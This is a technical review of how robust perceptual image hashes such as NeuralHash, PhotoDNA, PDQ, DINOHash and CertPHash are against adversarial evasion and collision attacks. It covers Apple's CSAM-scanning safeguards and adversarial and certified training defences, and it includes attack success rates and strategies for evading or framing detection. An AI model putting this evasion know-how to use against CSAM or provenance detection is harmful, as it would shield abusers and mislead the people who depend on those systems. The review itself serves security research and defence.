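The network should produce features separated by a very small angle for copies of the same photograph and by a large angle for different photographs. Apple trained it contrastively, moving features together when one image in a pair was an altered copy of the other and apart when the images were different. Nobody has to label the pairs, because the developer made the copies and knows which they are. *Apple's CSAM System … Walking A Fine Balance?* (2021), a second-hand account of Apple's technical summary, describes this as self-training on a range of transformations. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) gives transcoding, resizing and cropping as examples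 of changes that NeuralHash should tolerate, and adds that the network was not trained on CSAM.

The first row of the table shows that even a copy 1° from its original gets a different hash about four times in ten. The system must either achieve still smaller angles or accept hashes that nearly match, and which of these Apple intended is not entirely clear. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary* shows a colour photograph and its black-and-white version with the same hash. Forsyth (2021), in *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, an assessment that Apple published, also writes that simple operations will not change an image's fingerprint. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, however, read Apple's documents as counting near matches too. The distinction matters for the attacks below, because changing one bit defeats a system that requires identical hashes but may not affect one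 that tolerates several changed bits.

### Attacks on the 2021 model

On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Yvgar published a working copy of NeuralHash. According to MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021), Yvgar had found the code hidden in iOS 14.3 and rebuilt it in Python. Another user produced a collision within hours. A few weeks later, a website displayed pictures of kittens that someone had altered to have the same hash as a picture of a dog.

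Struppek and colleagues then measured how reliably such attacks work. With white-box access, they gave 90.81% of 10,000 images the hash of an unrelated image. In a second test, they changed the hash every time while leaving the image's appearance almost intact. This second result is less conclusive than it sounds, because they counted a change of a single bit as a success.

Madden, Bhavsar and colleagues (2024) judged deployed hashes much more favourably in *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks*. They argued that earlier researchers had ignored the limits real attackers face. Their attacker had black-box access, could make up to 5,000 queries per image, and had to keep visible distortion below a fixed limit. They ran several attack algorithms against NeuralHash, PDQ and PhotoDNA, using 100 ImageNet photographs.

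| Hash | Highest success rate, collision | Highest success rate, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash | 0% | 28% |
| PDQ | 0% | 1% |
| PhotoDNA | 0% | 92% |

The collision results are reassuring with respect to attackers of this kind, but the evasion results do not support a general claim of robustness, because one of the three hashes failed in 92% of cases.

Madden and colleagues also set a demanding standard for evasion. They required at least 30% of the bits to change, which for NeuralHash means 29 of 96, whereas Struppek and colleagues required one. Madden and colleagues chose 30% because most pairs of different images are at least that far apart, but they note that many ordinary edits change fewer than 10% of the bits. A system with a match threshold of 10% would miss an image with 15 changed bits, yet Madden and colleagues would count that attack as a failure. The true evasion rate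 against such a system could therefore be well above 28%.

A more tolerant match threshold would make evasion harder but increase the number of images flagged. Imperial College London's *Deep perceptual hashing is not robust* describes another learned hash that remains vulnerable to evasion. At the two loosest thresholds the paper considers, a messaging service would have to flag one in ten and one in five of all images sent.

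The limit on queries is also less realistic for a hash on users' own devices than for one on a company's server, because an attacker can query a local model as often as their computer allows. Madden and colleagues acknowledge that slow software limited how many images and queries they could process, and they cite earlier attacks on PDQ and PhotoDNA that used far more queries and had much higher success rates. Bhatia and Meng found that NeuralHash's approximate linearity helps even black-box attackers.

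As a defence, Madden and colleagues proposed flipping a random tenth of the bits in every hash, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn from queries. The highest evasion rate fell from 28% to 2% against NeuralHash and from 92% to 27% against PhotoDNA. However, they reran only their earlier attacks and did not design new ones against the defence. The noise would also change about ten of NeuralHash's 96 bits even for an exact copy, so the system could not require identical hashes.

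### Evidence about adversarial training

Apple has not stated whether it trained NeuralHash on adversarial examples, and neither its threat-model review nor Forsyth's assessment mentions the method. This is only weak evidence that Apple didn't use it, since a company might keep a security measure secret. The omission from the threat-model review is stronger evidence, because Apple discusses images "adversarially perturbed to cause false NeuralHash matches" in that document and relies on checks outside the network to catch them. If Apple had made the network itself more resistant, the review would have been an obvious place to mention it.

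The 100% evasion rate is weak evidence because evasion requires changing only one of the hash's 96 bits. Even if adversarial training had made the hash so stable that an attacker could flip any given bit in only 3% of images, the attacker could still flip at least one bit in about 95% of images, assuming the bits were independent. The 90.81% collision rate is better evidence, since a collision with an identical hash requires all 96 bits to match. Even so, a fair comparison would need an adversarially trained version of the same network, attacked within the same budget.

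The 2021 model therefore probably had no adversarial training, though this has not been proven. Struppek and colleagues thought the method "might improve its robustness", but that an updated network would very likely remain vulnerable. These judgements are compatible, since adversarial training greatly improved the image classifiers in the previous section, yet attacks still defeat the best of them on about a quarter of test images. Researchers have since tried the method on hashes, as the next section describes.

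### Apple's checks outside the network

Apple planned several checks between a matching hash and a report to the authorities. Apple uses "match threshold" for the number of matching photographs an account needs before anyone can look at them. To avoid confusion with the threshold on hash distance, this number is the "account threshold" below. The checks would work as follows:

1. The phone attaches an encrypted record to each upload. The phone cannot tell whether the photograph matched.
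2. Apple's servers can decrypt the records of matching photographs only after an account passes the account threshold, initially 30.
3. A second, independent perceptual hash on the server compares a reduced version of each matching photograph with the known material.
4. If the second hash confirms the match, a human reviewer looks at the reduced versions and decides whether to disable the account and report it.

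Apple also kept the list of known hashes secret and included a hash only if organisations under at least two different governments had supplied it.

| Check | Evasion | Crafted collisions | Natural collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret list | Little help | Attacker does not know which hash to aim for | No help |
| Account threshold | Makes evasion easier | Attacker must plant about 30 images | Strong if errors are independent |
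| Second hash | No help | Attacker must also fool a hash they cannot inspect | Helps if the two hashes make different mistakes |
| Human review | No help | Reviewer sees a harmless picture | Reviewer sees a harmless picture |

These checks make it much harder to frame someone. The round-up *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021) quotes the journalist Russell Brandom, who pointed out that an attacker would need access to the secret hashes, more than 30 colliding images, and a way to get them onto the victim's phone. The second hash is a particularly good defence because an attacker cannot compute its gradients. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer's finding that collisions rarely carry over between learned and hand-built hashes also supports using a second hash, though Apple did not disclose which kind it would be.

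The security researcher Bruce Schneier doubted that the second hash was part of the original design, since Apple's first specification did not discuss it. The blog Educated Guesswork also notes that Apple did not mention it in the initial announcement. If Schneier is right, Apple responded to the risk of crafted collisions by adding a check that runs after the network, without changing the network itself.

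The later checks don't help against evasion, because a photograph that fails to match never reaches them. The account threshold also helps the evader. If an attack hid 98% of the images in an account, the account would need about 1,500 images to reach the threshold of 30 matches. Forsyth argued that users could not learn which images were safe to upload because the system gave them no feedback. That argument is weaker once attackers have extracted the network and can compute hashes themselves.

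Educated Guesswork suggests that the design assumed no serious attempts at evasion. Apple planned to scan only photographs being uploaded to iCloud, so people could avoid detection by not uploading them. On that assumption, there was little reason to give up clean accuracy and use more computation to resist evasion. The assumption would fail in a system that scanned every message, because users could not opt out so easily.

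Apple based the account threshold on an estimate of how often natural collisions occur. It compared 100 million ordinary photographs with the real list and found three false matches. It then assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times the measured rate, and chose a threshold that would keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. At the assumed rate, a library of 100,000 photographs would contain 0.1 false matches on average, and reaching the threshold of 30 would be almost impossible.

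The calculation works only if false matches are roughly independent. The researcher Sarah Jamie Lewis noted that if one photo in a burst of the same subject matches by accident, the others may match as well. The error rate may also depend on what people photograph. Apple ran a separate test on about 500,000 images of adult pornography and found no false matches, but that result is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six in a million. A later study of faces showed that content affects the error rate a great deal.

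### Later versions

When the first collisions appeared, Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted hash was not the version it would use to detect CSAM. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that he expected collisions in the final system too, although Apple might change the hash before launch. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple cancelled the scanning plan in December 2022, but that the hash is still on Apple's devices and Apple has not disclosed what it is for.

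They extracted a network and hash matrix from an iPhone running iOS 16.2. They did not compare the weights with those from 2021, so their work does not show whether Apple had changed them by then. A tool written for the earlier model could still convert the files, which suggests that the format and architecture were the same.

Apple updated the NeuralHash files on macOS around the end of 2023. The new model uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report that Apple also trained it at this lower precision. Apple gave no explanation. Madden and colleagues also mention that Apple has updated the algorithm and keeps the details confidential.

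Lower precision usually saves memory and computation. It doesn't indicate adversarial training, but it doesn't rule it out either, because Apple could have changed the training data or the loss at the same time. Repeating the 2021 attacks on the new weights within the same budget would be a test, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could run the new model only as a black box. They used it to search for natural collisions.

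### Natural collisions among faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces and the same number of images without people. They repeated this with faces blurred to several degrees, since people who share illegal images may blur faces to hide identities. They then checked pairs with matching hashes by eye and counted those whose images were clearly different.

| Images | Collisions, iOS 16.2 model | Collisions, later macOS model |
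|---|---|---|
| No people | 0 | 0 |
| Faces | 12 | 12 |
| Faces, light blur | 12 | 50 |
| Blur on the face only | 6 | 90 |
| Faces, medium blur | 126 | more than 500 |
| Faces, heavy blur | 270 | more than 1,000 |

The later model did no better on clear faces and considerably worse on blurred ones. Apple may have made the hash more stable and, as a result, worse at separating different images, but lower precision or different training data could have had the same effect.

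Biased bits help to explain the collisions because they make two hashes more likely to match. In a good hash, each bit is 1 for about half of all images. For images without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For clear faces, 30 of the 96 bits fell outside that range, and for heavily blurred faces 61 did. If a bit is 1 with probability p, two images agree on it with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 50% when p is 0.5 and 68% when p is 0.8.

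Bias accounts for only a small part of the problem. If the bits were biased but independent, faces would have the equivalent of about 86 unbiased bits, and the first collision would be expected after about 2^43.5 images. It actually appeared after about 2^16. Most of the loss comes from correlated bits, which partly repeat the same information. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that for clear faces, NeuralHash resists collisions about as well as an ideal 30.7-bit hash.

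Two random face photographs from this collection have about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of sharing a hash. In the earlier table, that probability corresponds to an angle of about 36° between their features. The real angles vary from pair to pair, and a few unusually close pairs probably cause most of the collisions.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also project their results to larger collections, estimating that among 100 million clear faces, 5.46% would share a hash with at least one different face. This percentage grows with the collection because every added photograph can collide with all the others. Apple's system would compare each photograph only with a fixed list, so the figure is not the chance that it would wrongly match a user's photograph with illegal material.

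By a rough calculation, if the list held a million hashes of portraits like those in the study, any similar portrait on a user's phone would have about a 1 in 1,750 chance of a false match, roughly 570 times Apple's cautious assumption. If the errors were independent, someone with 10,000 such portraits would still have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of reaching 30 matches. With 50,000, the chance would be about 40%, and the user would depend on the second hash and the human reviewer to catch the errors.

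This example is deliberately severe. The study used mostly frontal portraits, which resemble each other more than ordinary photographs do, and Apple's test against the real list found far fewer false matches. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations that hold CSAM to help them test it directly, but had received no positive response by the time they submitted the paper. Their figures are strong evidence that the error rate depends on content, but much weaker evidence of what the rate would be in use.

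They also found that NeuralHash missed about two-thirds of the pairs they judged to be the same or nearly the same image. This figure overstates the failure by Apple's standard, because they counted some photographs with very similar poses as the same image, whereas NeuralHash is supposed to recognise altered copies of one photograph. They also required identical hashes. Accepting near matches would reduce the misses but add false matches.

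### The same problem in PhotoDNA

PhotoDNA does not use a neural network, so testing it can help show whether the weakness is specific to learned hashes. It produces 1,152-bit hashes and compares them by the ℓ2 distance or a similar measure. Microsoft has not disclosed PhotoDNA's threshold, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used the clear faces to test two values that earlier research recommended.

| PhotoDNA threshold | False matches | Share of similar images missed |
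|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 | 24.1% |
| 175 | 32 | 17.8% |

The earlier research found no false matches below a distance of 200 and put the share of missed images below 1%. The new results are clearly worse on both counts. At a threshold of 175, PhotoDNA's longer hash had more false matches than the 96-bit NeuralHash, so a longer hash does not necessarily resist collisions better.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel contrast their results with the often-quoted claim that PhotoDNA makes at most one false match in 50 billion. At the stricter threshold, they found one false match in a collection of 202,599 images, which is an error rate of 1 in about 20 billion pairwise comparisons. This is fairly close to the claimed rate if the claim was about comparisons, especially since the measured rate rests on a single false match. If the claim was about images, as the published requirement for such systems is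 worded, the measured rate is far higher. The claim comes from 2019 testimony that does not explain how the figure was derived.

PhotoDNA's results also matter for Apple's second hash. If faces cause errors in hashes of very different designs, two hashes may be wrong about the same pairs of images more often than chance. The study does not report whether any pair of faces collided under both.

### Crafted and natural collisions need different training

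Adversarial training would not necessarily reduce natural collisions, such as two unmodified faces that share a hash. It trains the network to react less to small, carefully chosen changes, and a natural collision involves no such change. Training would not make the two faces' features more distinct unless the developer happened to include that pair in the training data.

Training against evasion could even increase false matches, because the network may learn to ignore some of the small differences that distinguish one face from another.

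A more direct remedy would be to search large collections of unmodified faces for pairs with similar features and train the network to separate them. This resembles adversarial training, but searches real photographs instead of perturbations. It would do little to prevent crafted collisions, because an attacker can change an image's features much more than they vary naturally between photographs.

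Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest that a longer hash might also help, though it would reveal more about the image. The benefit would depend on the angles between features. With 192 random hyperplanes instead of 96, the chance of identical hashes at 36° would fall from 1 in 2 billion to about 1 in 4 × 10^18. At 1° it would fall only from 59% to 34%, so very close faces would still collide often. Genuine copies at that angle would also match less often.

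Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel reported their findings to Microsoft and Apple before publishing. Microsoft began discussing the findings with them. They say Apple reproduced all of their NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problems and was investigating solutions, but they do not describe those solutions. Their report was about natural collisions, so Apple could fix everything in it without adversarial training.

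## Hashes trained on the attacks found against them

Researchers first applied adversarial training to hashes in image search, not in scanning for known pictures. An image search engine that uses hashes stores a binary code for every picture in its database and returns the pictures whose codes are nearest to the query's. Similarity is broader here than for NeuralHash. The developer uses class labels to train the network to give any two photographs of dogs nearby codes, even if they show different dogs. An evasion attack alters a query so that the search returns irrelevant pictures. A targeted attack makes the search return pictures of a class the attacker has chosen, which is the closest equivalent of a collision attack.

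### A target code for attacked images

Class labels show which pictures belong together, but not what hash code those pictures should have. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Semantic-Aware Adversarial Training for Reliable Deep Hashing Retrieval* that this leaves both the attack and the training step without a fixed target.

Bai, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Targeted Attack for Deep Hashing based Retrieval*, altered an image to bring its code close to those of a set of images from the target class, by aiming at a single "anchor code" that represents the set. *Targeted Attack and Defense for Deep Hashing* (2021) used a small network to produce the target codes, then trained the hash on the resulting attacks. Wang, Lin and Li (2022), in *CgAT*, credit the 2021 paper with the first adversarial training method for image search, which pulled the code of an attacked image back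 towards that of the original. They criticise the method for choosing the attack's target class at random, which often produced weak training examples, and for doing too little to keep different classes apart.

Wang and colleagues aim instead at a "centre code", which is as close as possible to the codes of relevant images and as far as possible from those of irrelevant ones. Each bit adds to the Hamming distance separately, so its best value does not depend on the others. If the bits are written as +1 and −1, the centre code is

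b* = sign( Σ wᵢ bᵢ⁽ᵖ⁾ − Σ wⱼ bⱼ⁽ⁿ⁾ )

The first sum covers the relevant images and the second the irrelevant ones, and the weights w compensate for any difference in the sizes of the two groups. Here is a small example with four bits, three pictures of dogs and three other pictures:

| | Bit 1 | Bit 2 | Bit 3 | Bit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for dogs (1101, 1001, 1110) | +3 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Sum for others (0111, 1100, 0110) | −1 | +3 | +1 | −1 |
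| Difference | +4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Centre code | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two of the three dog pictures have a 1 as their second bit, but so do all the pictures of other things. A 1 there does not help to pick out dogs, so the centre code has a 0.

One round of training then has three steps:

1. Calculate the centre code b* of each training image from the network's current codes.
2. Use projected gradient descent to find the altered image x′ within the budget that maximises −(1/K) b*·f(x′).
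3. Update the weights to minimise L_ori − (1/K) b*·f(x′).

K is the number of bits, f(x′) is the list of the network's outputs before rounding to bits, and L_ori is the hash's ordinary training loss. The product b*·f(x′) is large when the outputs agree with the centre code, so the attack lowers it and the training raises it. Both steps use the unrounded outputs because rounding destroys the gradient. Using a formula for b* saves time because the codes change with every update, and a separate network that produced the targets would need repeated retraining.

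Yuan and colleagues use nearly the same construction under the name "mainstay code".

### Precision under stronger attacks

The usual measure of an image search is mean average precision. For each query, the tester takes the precision at every rank where a relevant picture appears and averages those values, then averages over all queries. If the relevant pictures are at ranks 1, 2 and 5, the values are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and their average is 0.87. If an attack pushes them down to ranks 4, 5 and 6, the average falls to 0.38.

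Wang and colleagues report that their method improved defence over the 2021 method by averages of 18.61%, 12.35% and 11.56% on three public image collections, respectively. These figures compare the two defences, so they do not show the gain over an undefended hash or any loss of performance on clean images.

They also depend on the attacks in the test. *Reliable and Efficient Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Deep Hashing-Based Retrieval* (2023) introduced a stronger attack, PgA, and trained a hash on the images it produced. The hash then had the following mean average precision on NUS-WIDE, one of the three collections:

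| Queries | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70.51% | 68.50% | 62.34% |
| HAG, the earliest attack | 45.26% | 51.32% | 52.26% |
| SDHA, a later attack | 34.67% | 45.28% | 51.03% |
| PgA | 26.72% | 37.70% | 49.70% |

The 16-bit hash kept almost two-thirds of its clean precision under HAG but only 38% under PgA, even though it had been trained on PgA's examples. Testing only with HAG would therefore overstate its robustness. The precision left under PgA may be no better than chance, because a random ranking scores roughly the share of the database that is relevant to the query. At 64 bits, the choice of attack made much less difference.

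In the table, precision on clean images fell by 8 points between 16 and 64 bits, while precision under PgA rose by 23. A longer code can hold more information, so clean precision should have stayed level or risen. Adversarial training probably lowered clean precision while improving robustness, as it does in classifiers, but only a comparison with hashes of the same lengths trained without it could confirm this.

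### A perceptual hash for AI-generated images

Centre codes would not suit a scanner for known images, because they would pull attacked pictures of every dog towards the same code. The scanner has to distinguish one photograph of a dog from another, so each image needs its own target.

*ARIA Adversarially Robust Image Attribution for Content Provenance* (2022) presented a defence for networks that trace images to their source. It assumed an attacker with white-box access because C2PA, an industry standard for recording where media come from, recommends computing hashes on the user's side to protect privacy. This gives users access to the network, which is also how NeuralHash was exposed.

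DINOHash has a similar purpose. In *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images*, Singhi, Yadav and colleagues (2025) propose that companies hash every picture their image generators produce and store the hashes in an encrypted registry, so that anyone could check whether a picture came from one of those generators. Evasion would hide the origin of a generated picture, and a collision could make a genuine photograph appear AI-generated. Singhi and colleagues believe they are the first to train a deep perceptual hash adversarially, but this is doubtful unless the claim excludes both image search and *ARIA*.

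DINOHash starts from DINOv2, a network trained without labels to produce features that cropping, blurring and colour changes barely affect. Principal component analysis reduces the 768 features to 96 uncorrelated numbers, and the sign of each number gives one bit. NeuralHash uses a random matrix at this stage, and correlated bits caused most of its excess collisions among faces. DINOHash's approach should help, but it removes correlations only on average over the images used for the analysis, so bits can still be correlated within a narrow group such as portraits.

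This affects the claimed rate of false matches, which Singhi and colleagues calculate rather than measure. Their formula assumes that the bits are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1. They suggest, as an example, counting two hashes as a match if fewer than 8 bits differ, and the formula then gives one false match in about 6 × 10^18 pairs. NeuralHash also has 96 bits, and its false-match rate on faces was many orders of magnitude higher than a formula of this kind predicts.

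### Training towards the original hash

Singhi and colleagues first tried to make the hash H of an attacked image x′ agree with the same model's hash of the clean image x:

min over H of the sum of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖H(x′) − H(x)‖₁ ]

The model collapsed and gave every image the same hash, the extreme result of training only against evasion.

Their solution was to replace H(x) with H_orig(x), the hash that the original model gave the clean image before fine-tuning. These targets stay fixed and differ from image to image. If the bits are balanced, a constant hash would now get about half of them wrong. The procedure is as follows:

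1. Take 256 images from DiffusionDB, a collection of AI-generated pictures, and compute the original model's 96 outputs for each.
2. Attack the current model with ten steps of APGD, an improved form of projected gradient descent, at a budget of ε = 8/255.
3. Update the current model so that its outputs for the attacked images move back towards the original model's outputs for the clean ones.
4. Repeat until the model has had 20,000 updates.

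In total, the model sees 5.12 million attacked images, counting repeats. The loss for one image is

L(x) = CE(Ĥ(A(x)), Ĥ_orig(x)) + 500 × CE(Ĥ(x), Ĥ_orig(x))

where A(x) is the attacked image, Ĥ is the model without the final rounding to bits, and CE is the cross-entropy, which penalises outputs that point to the wrong bit. The second term asks the model to keep the original hash for the clean image as well. Singhi and colleagues added it because it made training converge faster.

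The weight of 500 on the clean term makes the fine-tuning very conservative. An update that raised the clean term by 0.001 would have to lower the attacked term by more than 0.5 to reduce the total loss. Since the model starts as an exact copy of the original, there is nothing to correct on clean images at first, and the clean term mainly keeps the model from drifting.

Training a network to match a frozen copy's output on the clean image requires no labels, so it can work for other networks too. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned CLIP, which matches images with captions, on attacked images without labels. They report that distances between its features then measured visual similarity better than existing methods did and were harder to attack.

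### Results under attack

Singhi and colleagues tested DINOHash with 100 steps of APGD. They compared DINOHash with NeuralHash and with Stable Signature, which builds an invisible watermark into generated images.

| Budget | DINOHash | NeuralHash | Stable Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 62.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | 64.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DINOHash clearly does better than the other two, but the paper does not name the metric, and two readings are plausible. If the figures are the share of attacked images that still match, the attack fails nearly two times in three. Elsewhere, the paper usually measures hashes by bit accuracy, the share of bits that stay the same. Unrelated images agree on half their bits by chance. If the figures are bit accuracy, the attack flips about 34 to 36 of DINOHash's 96 bits on average, and a system that requires fewer than 8 differing bits for a match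 would miss most of the attacked images.

The higher score at the larger budget is also suspicious. Every change allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a perfect attack would do at least as much damage at the larger budget. Unless the two tests used different images, the attack at 8/255 missed some of the worst changes, and the 64.8% score is too high.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Singhi and colleagues do not report how DINOHash performed under attack before fine-tuning, and DINOHash differs from NeuralHash in architecture, training data and, above all, size. DINOv2 networks of the type used here have about 86 million parameters, nearly 50 times as many as NeuralHash. The near-total failure of NeuralHash suggests that a hash needs some defence, but part of DINOHash's advantage could come from DINOv2.

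The same paper does include a before-and-after test of a different system, a classifier that detects AI-generated images. Its training also pulled the features of attacked images towards the original network's features for the clean ones. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 64.4% on clean images and rose from 64.7% to 84.5% on images attacked at 4/255. The fine-tuned detector therefore scored 20 points higher on attacked images than on clean ones. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a competent attack should never improve accuracy. Until someone explains this result, it is poor evidence for the method.

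Sun and colleagues later evaded DINOHash in every white-box trial, using ℓ2 budgets of 40 to 180. By comparison, changing every value in their images by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 norm of only about 28. The trials show that the hash does not withstand changes much larger than those it was trained on, but they don't measure how well it resists changes within its training budget or whether the training helped.

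The results may not apply to every version of DINOHash either. *DINOHash*, a 2025 workshop paper that Struppek co-wrote, announced a free public release of the model. proteus-photos now recommends two models on its *DINOHash* page. The larger produces 512 bits, and the other, which produces 96, uses a smaller network than the one tested. It is not clear from the page which of the released models had adversarial training, so users would have to test the version they download.

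### Results on ordinary edits

Singhi and colleagues ran a demanding test of ordinary edits on a million DiffusionDB images. They imitated a screenshot by cropping 20% from each side, which leaves 36% of the picture, and compressing it heavily. They then changed the brightness or contrast, or applied one of two blurring filters. Finally, they erased a square and printed random text over the image.

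DINOHash's average bit accuracy was 12% higher than that of earlier hashing and watermarking methods. The advantage was mostly on blurring filters, since all the methods performed about equally well under changes in brightness and contrast. This supports the choice of DINOv2, which was trained to ignore crops and blur. It shows less about how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because measuring that would again require the figures from before fine-tuning. The test images also came from the same collection as the fine-tuning images, so performance on ordinary photographs could be lower.

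### Are hashes harder to fool than classifiers?

Singhi and colleagues argue that deep perceptual hashes are generally more robust than classifiers. They compare a classifier with 1,000 outputs to a hash with 1,000 bits. An attacker has to change only the output for the correct class to fool the classifier, but has to flip at least 500 bits to defeat the hash. In their experiment, attacks succeeded less often against hashes with more bits.

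The figure of 500 is far too high, because an evasion attack only has to exceed the match threshold. At the suggested threshold, the attack has to change 8 of 96 bits, or about 83 of 1,000. A system that still declared a match with 500 of 1,000 bits wrong would also match about half of all unrelated pairs.

If DINOHash's 96 outputs follow a normal distribution with a variance of 1, the eight closest to zero would typically be within about 0.1 of it. Flipping those eight bits would take a change in the outputs with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.17, while flipping the easiest 48 would take about 2.6, or 15 times as much. These estimates are rough, like those for the toy hash, but they show how much the claim depends on the threshold.

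The number of outputs is not a good measure of robustness, because all the outputs come from the same features and one change to an image can move many of them at once. In the paper's own test, NeuralHash scored 0.1% at 4/255, about as bad as an undefended classifier, which contradicts the general claim. Even if DINOHash's 62.0% is the share of images that still match, it is no higher than the 62.3% of the best ImageNet classifier in the earlier table at the same budget, though the tasks are too different to rank the two on these figures.

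Longer hashes may well be more robust than shorter ones. In the image search results above, precision under PgA rose from 26.72% at 16 bits to 49.70% at 64. Those results cover only hashes, however. A fair comparison with classifiers would attach a hash and a classifier to the same network, attack both within the same budget, and set the hash's threshold to keep false matches acceptably rare.

### Protection against crafted collisions

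According to Singhi and colleagues, adversarial training alone makes both evasion and collisions extremely difficult, even for an attacker who has the model's weights. But they report no collision test, and their loss contains no term that compares one image with another. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer could force collisions between nearly all pairs of images when the hash had no such training.

The training should still make collisions harder, because it limits how far any small change can move a hash. Two unrelated 96-bit hashes differ in 48 bits on average, and the suggested threshold allows at most 7 differences. A collision attack on a typical pair therefore has to flip at least 41 of the 48 differing bits, whereas evasion can flip any 8 bits. If no change within the budget could flip more than 40 bits, a collision between such a pair would be impossible, even if evasion remained easy.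 DINOHash would be in roughly this position if the results are read as bit accuracy, since attacks then flip about 35 bits on average.

But an attacker who wants a collision can look for an image whose hash is closer to the target than is typical. Among a million candidates, the closest would differ from the target in only about 25 bits if the bits were independent, and in fewer if they were correlated. The attacker would then have to flip only 18 of those bits. The perturbation budget is also less restrictive than in evasion, where the altered picture has to keep its content. A picture meant to flood a system with false alarms can look like anything.

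DINOHash was fine-tuned only on attacked versions of generated images, and its robustness on those may not carry over fully to photographs. This matters because the most harmful collision in a registry of generated images would probably start from a genuine photograph that someone wants to discredit. The fixed targets also train the new model to reproduce any natural collisions in the original, where two unrelated images have almost the same hash. A centre code, by contrast, moves away from irrelevant images.

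Singhi and colleagues argue that collisions are impossible in their full system because encryption hides the registered hashes. Encryption does protect other people's entries, but an attacker who has used a participating generator already has a registered picture and can compute its hash with the public model, which provides a target without breaking the encryption.

A developer could train against crafted collisions without changing the DINOHash loss. In some rounds, the attack would push an image's hash towards that of an unrelated image instead of just away from its own, and the training step would still pull it back to the original. The 2021 image search method already trained on targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues abandoned targeted attacks because randomly chosen targets made weak examples for training against evasion. A hash that has to resist both collisions and evasion would therefore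 probably need both targeted and untargeted examples.

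## Hashes with proved resistance: CertPHash and DualShield

Training on more kinds of attack still doesn't cover every possible change to an image. Even on a small picture, a budget of 8/255 allows far more combinations of pixel changes than anyone could try, so a later attacker with a better search may find one that training never produced. Certified training replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every change within the budget at once.

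### Bounds in place of attacks

Suppose a network has a single input, x. It multiplies x by 2, then by 3, then by 4, and applies ReLU after each of the first two multiplications. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves all others unchanged. An attacker can choose any x between −1 and 2 and wants the largest possible output, which is 48, at x = 2. A tester who tries only −1, 0 and 1 gets outputs of 0, 0 and 24, and so misses the maximum.

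Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries the whole range of inputs through the network instead of trying single values. Yang and colleagues use this network to illustrate it:

| Stage | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| Input | −1 | 2 |
| Multiply by 2 | −2 | 4 |
| ReLU | 0 | 4 |
| Multiply by 3 | 0 | 12 |
| ReLU | 0 | 12 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0 | 48 |

This proves that no permitted input gives an output above 48. The rule is almost as simple for real layers, which have many inputs and some negative weights. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes each range by its centre and its width. If the inputs can vary by ε around x₀, the outputs of a layer with weights W can vary by |W|·ε around a centre of W·x₀, where |W| means the weights with any minus signs removed.

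The resulting bounds are often too wide, because IBP treats the numbers in a layer as if they varied independently. Suppose two units both compute ReLU(2x) and the network subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0, but IBP gives each unit a range of 0 to 4, and therefore gives the difference a range of −4 to 4. A developer using IBP could not prove that the output stays below 3, even though no attack could change it.

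Linear bound propagation reduces this problem by bounding each value with linear expressions instead of two fixed numbers, but it takes more computation. According to *Position* (2025), IBP is more general, while linear relaxation methods usually give tighter bounds.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* that training can largely remove the looseness. IBP bounds can be quite weak for an arbitrary network, but they become tight when the network is trained to keep them low. Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst error, whereas adversarial training minimises the error that an attack finds, which is a lower bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports that the best current certified methods combine adversarial training with IBP, because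 earlier methods constrained the network too heavily and lost accuracy.

### How CertPHash trains and checks a hash

Yang and colleagues presented CertPHash in August 2025 as the first perceptual hash with certified robustness. CertPHash is a network that learns to imitate an existing hash. The developer computes the PhotoDNA or PDQ hash of every training image and uses it as the correct output, y. This gives training the fixed target that a hash otherwise lacks, as the original model's outputs did for DINOHash. Imitation also extends robust training to hand-built hashes, which have no weights to adjust.

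The training loss has three parts:

L = L_evasion + λ L_collision + μ L_func

The anti-evasion loss is an upper bound on ‖f(T(x) + δ) − y‖₁ for every δ within the budget. T(x) is the training image, sometimes after random edits such as rotation or compression, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences, which equals the Hamming distance when the outputs are bits.

The anti-collision loss is max(0, Δ − d), where Δ is the match threshold and d is a lower bound on the distance between the hashes of different images under perturbation. With a threshold of 90, a bound of 60 adds a penalty of 30, while a bound of 95 adds none.

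The functionality loss keeps the intervals inside the network narrow and balances the units that ReLU switches on against those it switches off. It matters mainly at the start of training. The budget rises gradually from zero to the target, and μ falls to zero over the same period.

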